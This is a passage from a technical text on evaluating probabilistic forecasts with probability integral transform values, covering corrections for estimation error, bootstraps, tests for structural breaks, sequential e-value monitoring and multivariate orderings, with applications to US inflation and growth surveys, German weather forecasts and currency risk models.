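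The Berkowitz test has the same problem. If the analyst fits the mean and variance on the test data, the converted values zₜ have mean 0 and variance 1 by construction. Only the correlation between neighbours can then affect the likelihood ratio, which behaves like a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom instead of three. The usual 5 per cent threshold of 7.81 therefore rejects a correct model only about 0.5 per cent of the time. For this model, the version that tests only for correlation, with a threshold of 3.84, has the intended 5 per cent size in large samples.

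### Two hypotheses about a fitted model

An analyst with a fitted normal model may want to know whether the data come from a normal distribution with some mean and variance. This is the family hypothesis, which Pournaderi calls the estimated-population null. A user of the forecast may instead want to know whether the particular distribution issued, say a normal with mean 15.2 and standard deviation 3.1, is right. Pournaderi calls this the issued-forecast null.

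The difference shows up when the analyst fits the model on R observations and tests it on P fresh ones. The sample mean is now independent of the test data, so its error adds to the variation. For the count of test observations below the fitted mean, the variance divided by P is

1/4 + φ(0)² · P/R ≈ 0.25 + 0.16 · P/R.

With P = R = 100, the standard deviation of the count is 6.4 rather than 5, so a test of the count at the nominal 5 per cent level rejects about 13 per cent of the time. Splitting the data makes the rejection rate too high, whereas fitting and testing on the same data made it too low.

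The extra rejections are false alarms under the family hypothesis, since the data really are normal, but they are correct under the issued-forecast hypothesis. A mean estimated from 100 observations is typically wrong by a tenth of a standard deviation, which makes the issued forecast slightly wrong, and the test sometimes detects this. The parameters are fixed numbers given the fitting data, so if the fresh outcomes follow the distribution with those parameters, their PIT values are exactly independent and uniform, and the ordinary table applies. The same is true if the forecaster re-estimates the model each period, as macroeconomic forecasters often do, provided that each forecast comes before its outcome.

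According to Corradi and Swanson, the effect of estimation error on a test of the family hypothesis vanishes in large samples only if P/R, the ratio of test sample size to fitting sample size, goes to zero. The ratio was about 1 for Diebold and colleagues' stock returns, so their large samples alone do not make the error negligible when testing whether returns follow some GARCH model. But their plots need no correction as checks of the forecasts they issued.

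### The conditional PIT

*The Conditional Probability Integral Transformation and Applications* (O'Reilly and Quesenberry, 1973) removes the unknown parameters before testing. The method uses a sufficient statistic, a summary of the sample that contains all its information about the parameters. For a normal sample, the sample mean and standard deviation are sufficient. Given their values, the distribution of the last observation does not depend on μ or σ, so the analyst can compute that observation's PIT value without knowing either. The analyst then sets the observation aside and repeats the step with the rest.

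In the normal case this amounts to predicting each observation from the ones before it. Let x̄ₖ₋₁ and sₖ₋₁ be the mean and standard deviation of the first k − 1 observations, with k − 2 as the divisor in the variance. For k = 3, …, n, compute

tₖ = (xₖ − x̄ₖ₋₁) / (sₖ₋₁ · √(1 + 1/(k − 1))), uₖ = Gₖ₋₂(tₖ),

where G with subscript ν is the cumulative distribution function of the Student t distribution with ν degrees of freedom. The factor √(1 + 1/(k − 1)) allows for the error in the running mean, and the fat tails of the t distribution allow for the error in the running standard deviation.

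Suppose the first four temperatures are 12, 16, 19 and 13 degrees. After two days the mean is 14 and the standard deviation 2.83. The third value gives t₃ = 5/(2.83 · 1.22) = 1.44, and with one degree of freedom u₃ = 0.81. A forecaster who treated 14 and 2.83 as the true parameters would get Φ(5/2.83) = 0.96, which looks extreme. After three days the mean is 15.67 and the standard deviation 3.51, so t₄ = −0.66 and, with two degrees of freedom, u₄ = 0.29.

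Each tₖ has exactly the stated t distribution, because it is a normal prediction error divided by an independent estimate of its size. The tₖ are also independent of each other. Shifting or rescaling the data leaves t₃, …, tₖ₋₁ unchanged, so they depend only on the shape of the sample, which in a normal sample is independent of the mean and standard deviation. Since tₖ depends on the earlier data only through their mean and standard deviation, it is independent of the earlier t values.

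From n observations the analyst gets n − 2 values that are exactly independent and uniform under the family hypothesis, whatever μ and σ are. With n = 100, a uniformity test on the 98 values has the right size when it uses the ordinary table of critical values. The issued-forecast hypothesis does not follow from this uniformity, because each t distribution is centred on a running mean rather than on μ. The PIT values are uniform over repeated samples even though none of the forecasts is the true distribution.

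E-values need this correction even more. Pournaderi uses the statistic exp(−τ²/2) · cosh(τz) to detect a shift of τ in either direction in a standardised observation z. Its mean is 1 if z is standard normal. If the analyst divides by a standard deviation estimated from a separate sample, z has a Student t distribution, and the statistic's mean is infinite for every τ above zero, because cosh grows exponentially while the tails of the t distribution shrink only as a power. Converting the t value to uₖ and then to Φ⁻¹(uₖ) restores a mean of 1.

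The method's main limitation is that few models have a suitable sufficient statistic. O'Reilly and Quesenberry worked out tests for the normal and exponential distributions and for linear regression with normal errors. In *Conditional Probability Integral Transformations and Goodness-of-Fit Tests for Multivariate Normal Distributions*, Rincon-Gallardo, Quesenberry and O'Reilly extended the approach to several outputs with an unknown covariance matrix. Pournaderi applies this version to a currency model. A GARCH model with Student t shocks has no suitable sufficient statistic. The result also depends on the order of the observations, so an analyst with unordered data must fix an order before looking at the data.

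### Bai's martingale transformation

For dynamic models, the econometrician Jushan Bai proposed in 2003 to leave the PIT values as they are and correct the test statistic. His method adapts a transformation that Estate Khmaladze introduced in 1981. Corradi and Swanson set out the argument. Let Ûₜ be the PIT values computed with the estimated parameters θ̂, and let

V̂(r) = (1/√T) · Σₜ (1{Ûₜ ≤ r} − r),

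where 1{·} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The largest absolute value of V̂ is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic multiplied by √T. In a large sample from a correct model,

V̂(r) ≈ V(r) + g(r)ᵀ · √T(θ̂ − θ).

Here V is the same function computed with the true parameters θ, and g(r) is the rate at which the expected share of PIT values at or below r changes with the estimates. The second term makes the critical values depend on the model and sometimes on the true parameters.

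Although the size of the estimation error is unknown, the analyst knows the shape of its effect, g, and can remove anything with that shape. Let h(s) be the vector (1, g′(s)) and let C(s) = ∫ₛ¹ h(v)h(v)ᵀ dv. The corrected function is

Ŵ(r) = V̂(r) − ∫₀ʳ h(s)ᵀ C(s)⁻¹ [∫ₛ¹ h(v) dV̂(v)] ds.

At each level s, the expression C(s)⁻¹ ∫ₛ¹ h dV̂ gives the coefficients from regressing the changes in V̂ above s on h. The formula subtracts the change at s that this regression predicts. Estimation error adds an exact multiple of g′ to the changes, so the regression predicts that part exactly and the subtraction removes it. For the normal model with σ = 1, h(s) is (1, −x, 1 − x²) with x = Φ⁻¹(s), so the correction is a regression on a constant, x and x².

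The constant in h removes a different constraint, which is that V̂ always returns to zero at r = 1 because every PIT value is at most 1. Without this constraint and the estimation error, Ŵ behaves in large samples like Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, under every correct model, so the same critical value works for all of them. The largest absolute value of Brownian motion between 0 and 1 exceeds 2.24 with a probability of 5 per cent.

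The method requires smooth conditional distributions, estimates whose error shrinks like 1/√T, and forecasts that use all the relevant past, but the series need not be stationary. It takes little computing but a good deal of algebra, because the analyst must derive g for each model. Kheifets (2018), in *Multivariate Specification Tests Based on a Dynamic Rosenblatt Transform*, describes the derivation as far from straightforward.

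The transformation still uses only the pooled PIT values. Corradi and Swanson explain that Bai's statistic therefore does not necessarily grow with the sample when a forecast leaves out part of the past, as the lazy forecast does for the series with autocorrelation 0.8. The rejection rate for such a forecast also differs from 5 per cent, because the critical value is correct only when the PIT values are independent.

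Kheifets's alternative test uses neighbouring pairs of PIT values. For every r₁ and r₂ between 0 and 1, his statistic compares the share of pairs with uₖ ≤ r₁ and uₖ₋₁ ≤ r₂ with the product r₁r₂. Like Hong and Li's test, it can detect dependence, but it needs no bandwidth. Removing the estimation error by a martingale transformation would be hard because each PIT value enters two pairs, so Kheifets finds the critical values by simulation. In his experiments, the test performed about as well as the pooled Kolmogorov–Smirnov test in some cases and better in others.

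### The parametric bootstrap

The parametric bootstrap replaces algebra with computing. Its steps, as Kheifets gives them for a time series, are:

1. Fit the model to the data, and compute the test statistic from the PIT values.
2. Simulate a series of the same length from the fitted model, one value at a time, so that each simulated value depends on the simulated past.
3. Fit the model again to the simulated series, and compute the statistic with the new estimates.
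4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Reject the model if the original statistic is above the 95th percentile of the simulated ones.

Step 3 must refit the model to each simulated dataset and compute the PIT values from the new estimates. The original statistic came from a model fitted to the same data it was tested on, so each simulated statistic must too. This step is easy to get wrong because the original estimates generated the simulated data and so seem the natural ones to use. Capasso and colleagues show that skipping the refitting gives the critical values for known parameters, which are the ones already in the uncorrected table.

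For the normal family, the method is equivalent to the Lilliefors test. Molin and Abdi (1998), in *New Table and Numerical Approximations for Kolmogorov-Smirnov/Lilliefors/Van Soest Normality Test*, drew 100,000 samples for each sample size, standardised each sample by its own mean and standard deviation, and recorded the largest gap between the empirical and normal distribution functions. Lilliefors had used only 1,000, so his critical values contain visible random error. One table is enough because the true mean and variance do not affect the distribution of the statistic. A gamma distribution's shape changes with its parameters, so the analyst must simulate from the fitted values. The test's size is then only approximately right, with an error that shrinks as the sample grows.

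The number of simulations also affects the test's size. Pournaderi recommends the p-value (1 + m)/(B + 1), where m is the number of simulated statistics at least as large as the observed one and B is the number of simulations. This p-value is exact when the simulated null distribution is exact. A test that instead interpolates its 5 per cent critical value from 199 simulations of a uniform statistic has a size of 5.45 per cent.

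Kheifets tested a nonlinear model of UK output growth and interest rates on 159 quarters of data. The test used 1,000 simulations and took 15 minutes. Refitting sometimes fails on a simulated series, and leaving out those series can bias the critical value, so he advises running more simulations when this happens. Refitting even 100 times is infeasible for a model that takes weeks to train.

The bootstrap's accuracy depends on the model that generates the simulated data. If the model gives the right distribution given yesterday's value but leaves out the value from the day before that, the simulated series lack some of the real dependence. Corradi and Swanson show that the critical values are then generally wrong.

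### Incomplete dynamics and the block bootstrap

Leaving out part of the past need not be a mistake. Suppose that

yₜ = 0.5 · yₜ₋₁ + 0.3 · yₜ₋₂ + eₜ,

with independent normal shocks eₜ. A forecaster who looks only at yₜ₋₁ should give a normal distribution with mean 0.71 · yₜ₋₁. That forecast is exactly right given yₜ₋₁, and its PIT values are uniform. However, successive forecast errors have a correlation of −0.21, so the PIT values are dependent. A test of full conditional calibration given the whole past should reject the forecast. A test of calibration given yₜ₋₁ should not.

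Corradi and Swanson developed tests for the second purpose. The simpler one uses the largest absolute value of V̂(r), without Bai's correction. Its critical values depend both on the estimation error and on the dependence left in the PIT values, so they resample the data in blocks:

1. Put each outcome in a row with the information used to forecast it.
2. Draw blocks of l consecutive rows at random, with replacement, and join them until the new series is as long as the original.
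3. Fit the model to the new series to get θ̂*, and compute its PIT values Uₜ* from these estimates.
4. Compute the largest absolute value, over r, of (1/√T) · Σₜ (1{Uₜ* ≤ r} − 1{Ûₜ ≤ r}).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and reject if the original statistic is above the 95th percentile of the results.

Each block keeps the dependence between the rows inside it, so the analyst does not have to model that dependence. Step 4 compares the new PIT values with the original ones rather than with the uniform distribution, because if the original data do not follow the model, the resampled data will not either. Subtracting the original shares leaves only random variation, so the critical value stays moderate even when the model is wrong and the original statistic is large.

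The first test can miss a forecast that is wrong given the stated information but has uniform PIT values overall. Their second test therefore checks the forecast separately in different parts of the information. With Zₜ₋₁ for the information used and F for the forecast, it takes the largest absolute value, over all u and v, of

(1/√T) · Σₜ (1{yₜ ≤ u} − F(u | Zₜ₋₁, θ̂)) · 1{Zₜ₋₁ ≤ v}.

In the series with autocorrelation 0.8, today's and yesterday's values are both negative 40 per cent of the time, but the lazy forecast implies 25 per cent. The statistic at u = v = 0 is therefore about 1.5 after 100 observations, and it grows with √T. Searching over all values of v takes a lot of computation when Zₜ₋₁ contains many variables, so the analyst can search only the observed combinations.

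These tests require the series to be strictly stationary, and the block length must grow with the sample, but more slowly than √T. In simulations, Corradi and Swanson found that results changed little with the number of resamples and that even 100 worked well. Choosing the block length is harder. *Nonparametric Block Bootstrap Kolmogorov-Smirnov Goodness-of-Fit Test* (Chandy, Schifano and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method to test the long-run distribution of a stationary series with fitted parameters. It sets the block length l to the cube root of the sample size, rounded up, which gives blocks of 10 for 800 observations.

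They note that the best block length depends on how strong the dependence is, and a calculation for two of the series they simulated shows why. Blocks of 10 reproduce about 91 per cent of the true variance of the sample mean when neighbouring values of a normal series correlate at 0.38, but only 31 per cent when they correlate at 0.92. Critical values from such short blocks are likely to be too low, although fitting a mean removes part of the variation that the blocks miss. Modelling the dependence would remove the need to choose a block length, but Chandy and colleagues warn that the test is unreliable if that model is far from the truth.

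### Pretrained models

A large pretrained model has millions or billions of fitted parameters, but it needs none of these corrections if its weights are frozen and the test data are new. The issued-forecast hypothesis then applies, regardless of how many weights there are or how the developer chose them. A rejection may be due only to errors in the estimated weights, but those errors are part of the forecast that users receive.

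The argument fails if the test data were also in the training data. For example, suppose an analyst fits 50 regression coefficients to 100 observations by maximum likelihood, with normal errors and random predictors. The residuals and the fitted error distribution then have about half the variance of the true errors. On the training data, 90 per cent intervals cover about 90 per cent of outcomes, and the PIT histogram looks flat. On new data, the prediction errors have about twice the true error variance, and the same intervals cover only about 59 per cent of outcomes.

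Recalibrating a model on the test set causes the same problem, even with frozen weights. In the extreme case, the analyst replaces each PIT value with the share of test-set PIT values at or below it. The new values are then 1/n, 2/n, …, 1 for any model, so the largest gap between their empirical CDF and the uniform CDF is 1/n, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can never reject. Widening every forecast by a single fitted factor has a much smaller effect, but the ordinary table of critical values is still wrong. Choosing among several models by their test-set histograms is also a form of fitting.

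The simplest remedy is to fit the recalibration on one part of the data and test the recalibrated forecasts on another. If data are too scarce to split, the parametric bootstrap is practical even for a very large model, because the analyst refits only the widening factor to each set of outcomes simulated from the recalibrated model and leaves the pretrained weights fixed. The bootstrap tests whether some value of the factor makes the forecasts correct, which is a family hypothesis with one unknown parameter.

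## US growth and inflation forecasts: when the process changes

US inflation was high and erratic in the 1970s, fell sharply in the early 1980s and stayed low for decades afterwards. No fixed distribution describes all those years, but the Rosenblatt transform still applies because Rosenblatt's theorem does not require a stationary series. However, pooling PIT values over the whole period can hide errors that cancel, and critical values can be wrong if they assume the series behaves the same way throughout.

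### Errors that cancel over time

Suppose outcomes follow N(−1, 1) in the first half of a period and N(1, 1) in the second. A forecaster who switches distributions at the right moment has PIT values that are uniform throughout. Another forecaster always issues the equal mixture of the two distributions. Half of all outcomes come from each component, so this forecaster's PIT values are also exactly uniform when pooled over the whole period.

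Within each half, the PIT values are far from uniform. A PIT value is above 0.5 when the outcome is above zero, which happens 16 per cent of the time in the first half and 84 per cent in the second. The first-half histogram falls from a height of 2 at the left edge to 0 at the right. The second-half histogram is its mirror image, and the two average to 1 everywhere.

A pooled Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is less likely to reject this forecast than a correct one. Among 100 PIT values from a correct model, the number above 0.5 has a standard deviation of 5. For this forecast the standard deviation is 3.7, because 50 of the values have a 16 per cent chance of exceeding 0.5 and the other 50 have an 84 per cent chance, so the count varies less than if every value had a 50 per cent chance.

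Tests for serial dependence do better. The average PIT value is 0.29 in the first half and 0.71 in the second, which gives neighbouring values a correlation of 0.53 over the whole period. But correct forecasts can also have dependent PIT values if they are made several steps ahead or use only part of the past. To allow for this, an analyst might use Corradi and Swanson's block bootstrap, which assumes a stationary series. With 100 forecasts and blocks of 10, each resampled series contains a random number of blocks from each half. The number of PIT values above 0.5 therefore has a standard deviation of about 11 under the bootstrap, instead of 3.7. The change has the same effect on the bootstrap as long-lasting dependence, and the critical value is much too high.

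### A search over all break dates

An analyst who knew the date of the change could test the two halves separately. Picking the date after looking at the PIT values, however, makes false rejections too common. Rossi and Sekhposyan (2013), in *Conditional Predictive Density Evaluation in the Presence of Instabilities*, search over all dates and allow for the search in the critical value. For P forecasts, let

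S(τ, r) = (1/√P) · Σₜ (1{uₜ ≤ r} − r),

where the sum covers the first fraction τ of the forecasts. S(1, r) is the pooled version that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses. The new statistic is the largest value, over τ and r, of

Q(τ, r) = [S(τ, r) − τ · S(1, r)]² + S(1, r)².

The first term is large if the share of PIT values at or below r differs before and after τ, and the second if that share differs from r over the whole period. In practice they search r from 0.1 to 0.9 and τ from 0.15 to 0.85, since very short subperiods contain too few forecasts.

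In the mixture example with 100 forecasts, about 42 of the first 50 PIT values are at or below 0.5, when a correct model would give 25. At τ = r = 0.5, the first term is therefore about 2.9 and the second is close to zero, while their sum would average about 0.3 for a correct model. The first term grows in proportion to the number of forecasts.

To find the critical value, the analyst estimates the covariance of the deviations 1{uₜ ≤ r} − r across levels r, allowing for serial correlation and for error in the fitted parameters. The analyst then simulates normal random paths with this covariance to get the distribution of the largest Q. In simulations with a correct model, the test rejected 3 to 5 per cent of the time at a nominal level of 5 per cent. When the model left out a lag but still gave the right distribution for the information it used, the test rejected 6 to 10 per cent of the time.

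Rossi and Sekhposyan compared three tests on simulated series, with 500 observations for fitting and 100 forecasts. One used the full statistic, one used only the pooled term, and one used only the term for change.

| Error in a normal forecast | Full statistic | Pooled term only | Change term only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed shocks throughout | 50% | 52% | 3% |
| True mean and standard deviation rise by half, then fall to half their original values | 66% | 52% | 88% |
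| Skewed shocks in the last 40 forecasts | 78% | 63% | 72% |
| Skewed shocks in the last 20 forecasts | 27% | 21% | 33% |

The search loses little power when the error is constant and gains some when it is temporary. All three tests usually miss an error confined to the last 20 forecasts. The theory behind the critical values assumes that, under the null hypothesis, the parameters are constant and the forecaster estimates them from a growing sample. The search therefore tests a model with fixed parameters, but many macroeconomic forecasters deliberately let their parameters change.

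### Forecasts from rolling windows

A forecaster who expects the process to change can re-estimate the model each quarter using only the latest R quarters. This drops old data, but estimation error persists because the window never grows. In *Alternative Tests for Correct Specification of Conditional Predictive Densities* (2016; journal version 2019), Rossi and Sekhposyan test the issued-forecast hypothesis, which here covers the model, the estimation method and the window length together. The same model may therefore pass with a window of 40 quarters and fail with one of 80.

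For one-step forecasts, they use the ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Their 5 per cent threshold, simulated on a grid, is 1.34/√P, slightly below the usual 1.36/√P. Forecasts made several steps ahead need critical values that allow for serial correlation. These critical values were less reliable in a simulation of two-step forecasts, where the rejection rate for a correct model ranged from 5 to 12 per cent.

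This null hypothesis is almost never exactly true. To make it true in their simulations, Rossi and Sekhposyan had to adjust the true mean each period to match the forecaster's rolling estimate. In an ordinary series of independent N(μ, 1) outcomes, a forecast centred on the average of the last 40 values is slightly too narrow, because its errors have a variance of 1.025. But the largest gap in the PIT distribution is only 0.003, and detecting it would take about 200,000 forecasts. With the sample sizes available in macroeconomics, the test can detect only much larger gaps.

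Rolling windows also adapt to changes with a delay. When the mean jumps from −1 to 1, a forecast centred on the average of the last 40 outcomes is at first two standard deviations too low and takes 40 periods to catch up. During that time, about 80 per cent of PIT values are above 0.5. In a test of 200 forecasts that includes the whole transition, the expected largest gap is 0.07, below the 0.095 needed for rejection. The test pools all the PIT values, so it will often miss this kind of failure.

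### The Survey of Professional Forecasters

Each quarter, US forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters give probabilities for ranges of inflation and output growth in the current and next calendar years. They mostly use statistical models and then adjust the results by judgement. They do not disclose the models, so outsiders cannot correct for errors in the fitted parameters. Rossi and Sekhposyan averaged the probabilities across forecasters, fitted a normal distribution to each average and compared the distribution with the first published figure for the year.

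The table gives the results of both tests. The 2013 test used data up to 2011, starting in 1968 for current-year inflation and in 1981 for the other forecasts. The 2016 test used data from 1981 onward for all four forecasts. An asterisk marks rejection at the 5 per cent level.

| Forecast | 2013 statistic, search over dates | Date where it peaks | 2016 statistic, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, current year | 2.40* | fourth quarter of 1985 | 1.53* |
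| Growth, next year | 0.62 | fourth quarter of 1998 | 0.82 |
| Inflation, current year | 13.35* | second quarter of 1979 | 3.98* |
| Inflation, next year | 11.38* | fourth quarter of 1995 | 3.73* |

The inflation forecasts were badly miscalibrated. A statistic of 3.98 from 122 quarters means the cumulative distribution of the PIT values differed from the uniform one by as much as 0.36. For current-year inflation, the pooled term alone reaches 12.50 in the 2013 test, which is enough for a rejection without the search over dates. The search helped show when the forecasts went wrong. They were much better calibrated up to the middle of 1979. Afterwards, the forecasters gave far too much probability to very high and very low inflation rates. Rossi and Sekhposyan note that the date coincides with the start of Paul Volcker's chairmanship of the Federal Reserve and a major change in monetary policy.

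The dates are rough. The change term alone peaks in 1982 for current-year inflation and in 2004 for current-year growth, nearly two decades after the date in the table. A peak also doesn't prove that calibration was good on one side of it, and the forecasts were generally miscalibrated both before and after.

The main error in the next-year inflation forecasts was bias. Outcomes averaged 0.69 percentage points below the centre of the forecast, although a plot of the forecasts looked reasonable because the 90 per cent intervals contained every outcome. After Rossi and Sekhposyan shifted every forecast by this amount, the test no longer rejected them. They call the correction infeasible because it uses the whole sample. Estimating the shift on the test data also makes rejection less likely.

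The 2016 test assumes that the PIT values are independent, which is doubtful for this survey because each year's outcome is compared with four quarterly forecasts. The 122 quarters therefore contain only 31 outcomes. In the extreme case, if the four PIT values in each year were identical, the statistics would be twice as large as they should be. Halving them gives 0.77 for current-year growth, which is not significant, and 1.99 and 1.87 for inflation, which are still significant. The evidence against the inflation forecasts is therefore solid. It is weaker for current-year growth, although the 2013 test, which allows for serial correlation, also rejected that forecast.

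Rossi and Sekhposyan re-estimated Smets and Wouters's standard model of the US economy on rolling windows of 80 quarters, and tested 80 one-quarter-ahead forecasts from 1985 to 2004. The distributions for inflation, investment, hours worked and wages passed, though inflation's test statistic of 1.24 was not far below the threshold. Those for consumption (test statistic 2.22), the federal funds interest rate (1.87) and output growth (1.44) failed. The model gave too much probability to low consumption and output growth, and to both very low and very high interest rates.

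Rossi and Sekhposyan (2014), in *Evaluating predictive densities of US output growth and inflation*, examined a wider set of models that draw on many economic series. For most of these models, at least one test rejected the normal forecast distribution. Combinations of models did better, with a simple average fairly well calibrated for growth one year ahead and an average weighted by each model's posterior probability fairly well calibrated for inflation one quarter ahead. They also tested whether the average PIT value and the average squared PIT value stayed constant, again searching over break dates. Instability was more common at the one-year horizon and more pronounced for growth than for inflation.

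### Monitoring forecasts as data arrive

All these tests require the analyst to fix the sample in advance. A forecaster who checks the results every month and stops at the first significant one will reject correct models too often. For example, testing the average PIT value at the 5 per cent level at ten equally spaced times rejects a correct model about 19 per cent of the time. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) uses e-values to avoid this problem.

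Any probability density f on [0, 1] gives an e-value for a single PIT value, because the average of f(u) is 1 when u is uniform. The analyst is in effect betting that the PIT values follow f. Before each new outcome, the analyst estimates f from the earlier PIT values, either as a beta density, which can slope, peak or form a U, or as a smoothed histogram. The running product is

eₜ = f₀(u₁) · f₁(u₂) · … · fₜ₋₁(uₜ).

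If the forecasts are calibrated, the probability that this product ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The analyst can therefore check the product after every observation and, at α = 0.05, reject calibration as soon as it reaches 20.

In the mixture example, an analyst who knew the first-half density would typically see the product grow by about 40 per cent per observation. It would pass 20 after about nine observations and reach about 20 million after 50. If the analyst kept betting on the same density after the change, the product would shrink by a factor of about five per observation and lose the whole gain in ten observations. The rejection would still stand, because the guarantee covers the highest value reached at any time.

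Arnold and colleagues found this pattern when they tested forecasts of temperature, wind gusts and precipitation, made one to three days ahead, at 22 German weather stations from 2009 to March 2014. For one-day wind forecasts at Schwerin, the PIT histogram for the full period looks close to uniform and the final product is near zero, but at the end of 2011 the product had exceeded 10⁷. The forecasts were biased throughout, but the direction of the bias then reversed. This was one of 198 combinations of station, variable and lead time, but multiplying the p-value of 10⁻⁷ by 198 still gives only 0.00002.

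The path of the product can also suggest what to fix. For one-day temperature forecasts on the island of Helgoland, the product rose mainly in the first half of each year. The forecasts were biased from January to June and fairly well calibrated from July to December. The forecasters had fitted separate models for April to September and October to March, a split that did not match this pattern.

In simulations with 360 forecasts, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected biased forecasts more often than the e-values did, but the e-values were better at detecting forecasts that were too wide or too narrow. The e-values had power comparable to the standard tests only when the analyst could stop as soon as the e-value crossed the rejection threshold. Using only the final e-value gave lower power.

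Forecasts made h steps ahead need a further change, because their PIT values may be dependent. Arnold and colleagues divide the forecasts into h interleaved series, multiply the e-values within each series and average the products. This average is a valid e-value at a fixed date, but stopping when it first reaches 20 is not safe. For continuous monitoring, they average the highest product each series has reached and require that average to reach 20 · e · log h, where e ≈ 2.718. This threshold is about 38 for two-day forecasts and 60 for three-day forecasts.

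### Forecasts of one event, revised repeatedly

The Survey of Professional Forecasters collects up to eight successive distributions for the same calendar year, four in the year before and four in the year itself. Comparing them with the final outcome gives a PIT value for each, but these values all depend on the same outcome. In June 2026, Wilkinson and Ferro developed a test for such sequences that examines each revision as well as the final forecast.

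Their definition of calibration requires each forecast to be correct given all the earlier forecasts in the sequence. It follows that revisions must be unpredictable on average:

E[Fᵢ₊₁ | F₁, …, Fᵢ] = Fᵢ.

If the forecaster expects to raise the probability of a recession next quarter, the current probability is too low. A sequence of forecasts is a martingale if the expected value of the next forecast, given what is known now, equals the current forecast.

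To test it, the analyst draws a random value Xᵢ₊₁ from each revised forecast and finds its position in the previous one:

Zᵢ = Fᵢ(Xᵢ₊₁) for i = 1, …, n − 1, and Zₙ = Fₙ(Y).

The draws are synthetic observations, and only Zₙ uses the real outcome Y. Suppose a forecaster's distribution for growth is N(2, 1) in January and N(2.6, 0.64) in April. If the draw from the April distribution is 3.0, its PIT value under the January distribution is Φ(1) = 0.84.

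The April forecast is unknown in January, but if revisions are unpredictable, the average of the possible April forecasts is the January forecast. A draw from the April forecast therefore follows the January distribution. Its PIT value is uniform whatever the earlier forecasts were, so Z₁, …, Zₙ are independent and uniform for the same reason as in Rosenblatt's theorem.

Wilkinson and Ferro analyze two faulty forecasters who predict the sum of n independent standard normal shocks, revealed one at a time. One is reluctant to change her mind, so she moves only halfway from her last forecast to the best new one. Her upward revisions tend to follow positive shocks that she has not fully taken into account, so the synthetic PIT values depend on earlier forecasts.

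The other forecaster gives each shock a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. His forecast means are correct, so the standard check on point forecasts, which tests for predictable revisions of the mean, misses the error. The synthetic PIT values do show it, but often only faintly. On the normal scale their variance should be 1, but it is 0.63 when one shock remains after the revision and 0.93 when nine remain. Early in the sequence, most of the variation comes from draws from the forecaster's own distribution, which is too wide in both forecasts. The error is much clearer in the final PIT value, which uses the real outcome and has a variance of 0.25.

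The method's main limitation is that it mostly tests whether a forecaster revises consistently, and much less whether the forecasts match reality. If a well-calibrated sequence of forecasts for French growth were used by mistake as forecasts for US growth, it would fail only through its last PIT value. With eight forecasts a year, that is one PIT value in eight, so it makes sense to test the final PIT values separately as well.

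Passing the test also doesn't guarantee that the sequence of forecasts is a martingale. Wilkinson and Ferro construct three forecasts whose two synthetic PIT values are independent and uniform, even though a draw from the third forecast has a non-uniform PIT value under the first. Repeating the test with some of the revisions skipped can reveal such errors.

Wilkinson and Ferro have not applied the method to real forecasts. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the same news each quarter changes the forecasts for both the current year and the next, so synthetic PIT values from overlapping sequences would be dependent. The random draws also add noise, so two analysts can get different results from the same forecasts. A test could avoid the draws by using the revision function Fᵢ₊₁(Fᵢ⁻¹(t)), whose average must equal t at every level t if the sequence is calibrated. They leave that test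 to future work.

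## A risk model for nine currencies: the order of the outputs

A bank with positions in nine currencies needs a joint forecast of all nine returns, because its loss depends on whether they move together. Time puts the days in order, but the analyst has to choose an order for the nine returns within each day, since currencies have no natural order. N outputs have N! possible orders, which is 362,880 for nine currencies. If the model is right, the PIT values are independent and uniform in every order by Rosenblatt's theorem, so a test has the right size in any order fixed in advance, but its power against a wrong model depends on the order chosen.

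### One observation in two orders

Pournaderi illustrates this with two normal outputs that have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 under the model. The observation is (2, 0). Each PIT value is Φ(z), where the score z is the distance from the predicted value in units of the spread that remains:

first output, then second: z = (2, (0 − 0.9 · 2)/√0.19) = (2.00, −4.13)

second output, then first: z = (0, (2 − 0.9 · 0)/√0.19) = (0.00, 4.59).

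The PIT values are 0.977 and 0.000018 in the first order, and 0.5 and 0.999998 in the reverse order. Both orders produce an extreme value because two closely correlated outputs are 2 units apart. The second output is far below the 1.8 predicted from the first, and the first is far above the 0 predicted from the second. A test that flags only very small PIT values detects the problem in the first order but misses it in the reverse order.

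The squared scores add up to 21.05 in both orders, because

z₁² + z₂² = (x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²)/(1 − ρ²),

and this expression stays the same when x₁ and x₂ trade places. For any number of normal outputs with mean 0 and covariance matrix Σ, the total is xᵀΣ⁻¹x in every order. The order only determines how the total is divided among the scores.

That division affects any test that looks for a few large scores, such as the Simes test, which sorts the n p-values from smallest to largest and takes the minimum of n · p₍ᵢ₎/i. If the p-values are independent and uniform, this minimum is also uniform. Suppose the observation is (1, 0) instead. In one order the scores are 1.00 and −2.06, and the two-sided Simes p-value is 0.078, so the model passes at the 5 per cent level. In the other order the scores are 0.00 and 2.29, and the model fails with a p-value of 0.044.

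The effect grows with the number of outputs. Pournaderi considers 50 independent outputs and holds constant the sum of the squared differences, in standard deviations, between their true means and the model's. The Simes test rejects 36 per cent of the time if one output is off by 2.8 standard deviations, but 10 per cent of the time if all 50 are off by 0.4.

### Stacking outputs and time steps

To test a series of such forecasts, Diebold, Hahn and Tay (1998), in *Real-Time Multivariate Density Forecast Evaluation and Calibration*, write the outputs of each period one after another. N outputs over T periods become a single sequence of NT values:

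y(1,1), y(1,2), …, y(1,N), y(2,1), y(2,2), …, y(2,N), …

where the first number is the period and the second is the output. The PIT of each value uses the model's distribution given everything earlier in the sequence, which means all outputs from past periods and the outputs already listed for the current one. The theorem for a single series then covers the whole sequence.

They applied this to half-hourly returns of the German mark and the Japanese yen against the dollar in 1996. Two currencies have two orders, so there are four series of PIT values: the mark alone, the yen given the mark, the yen alone, and the mark given the yen. The forecasts came from RiskMetrics, J.P. Morgan's risk system, which uses a joint normal distribution and updates each variance by

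σₜ² = λ · σₜ₋₁² + (1 − λ) · yₜ₋₁².

The covariance follows the same rule, with the product of the two returns in place of the square.

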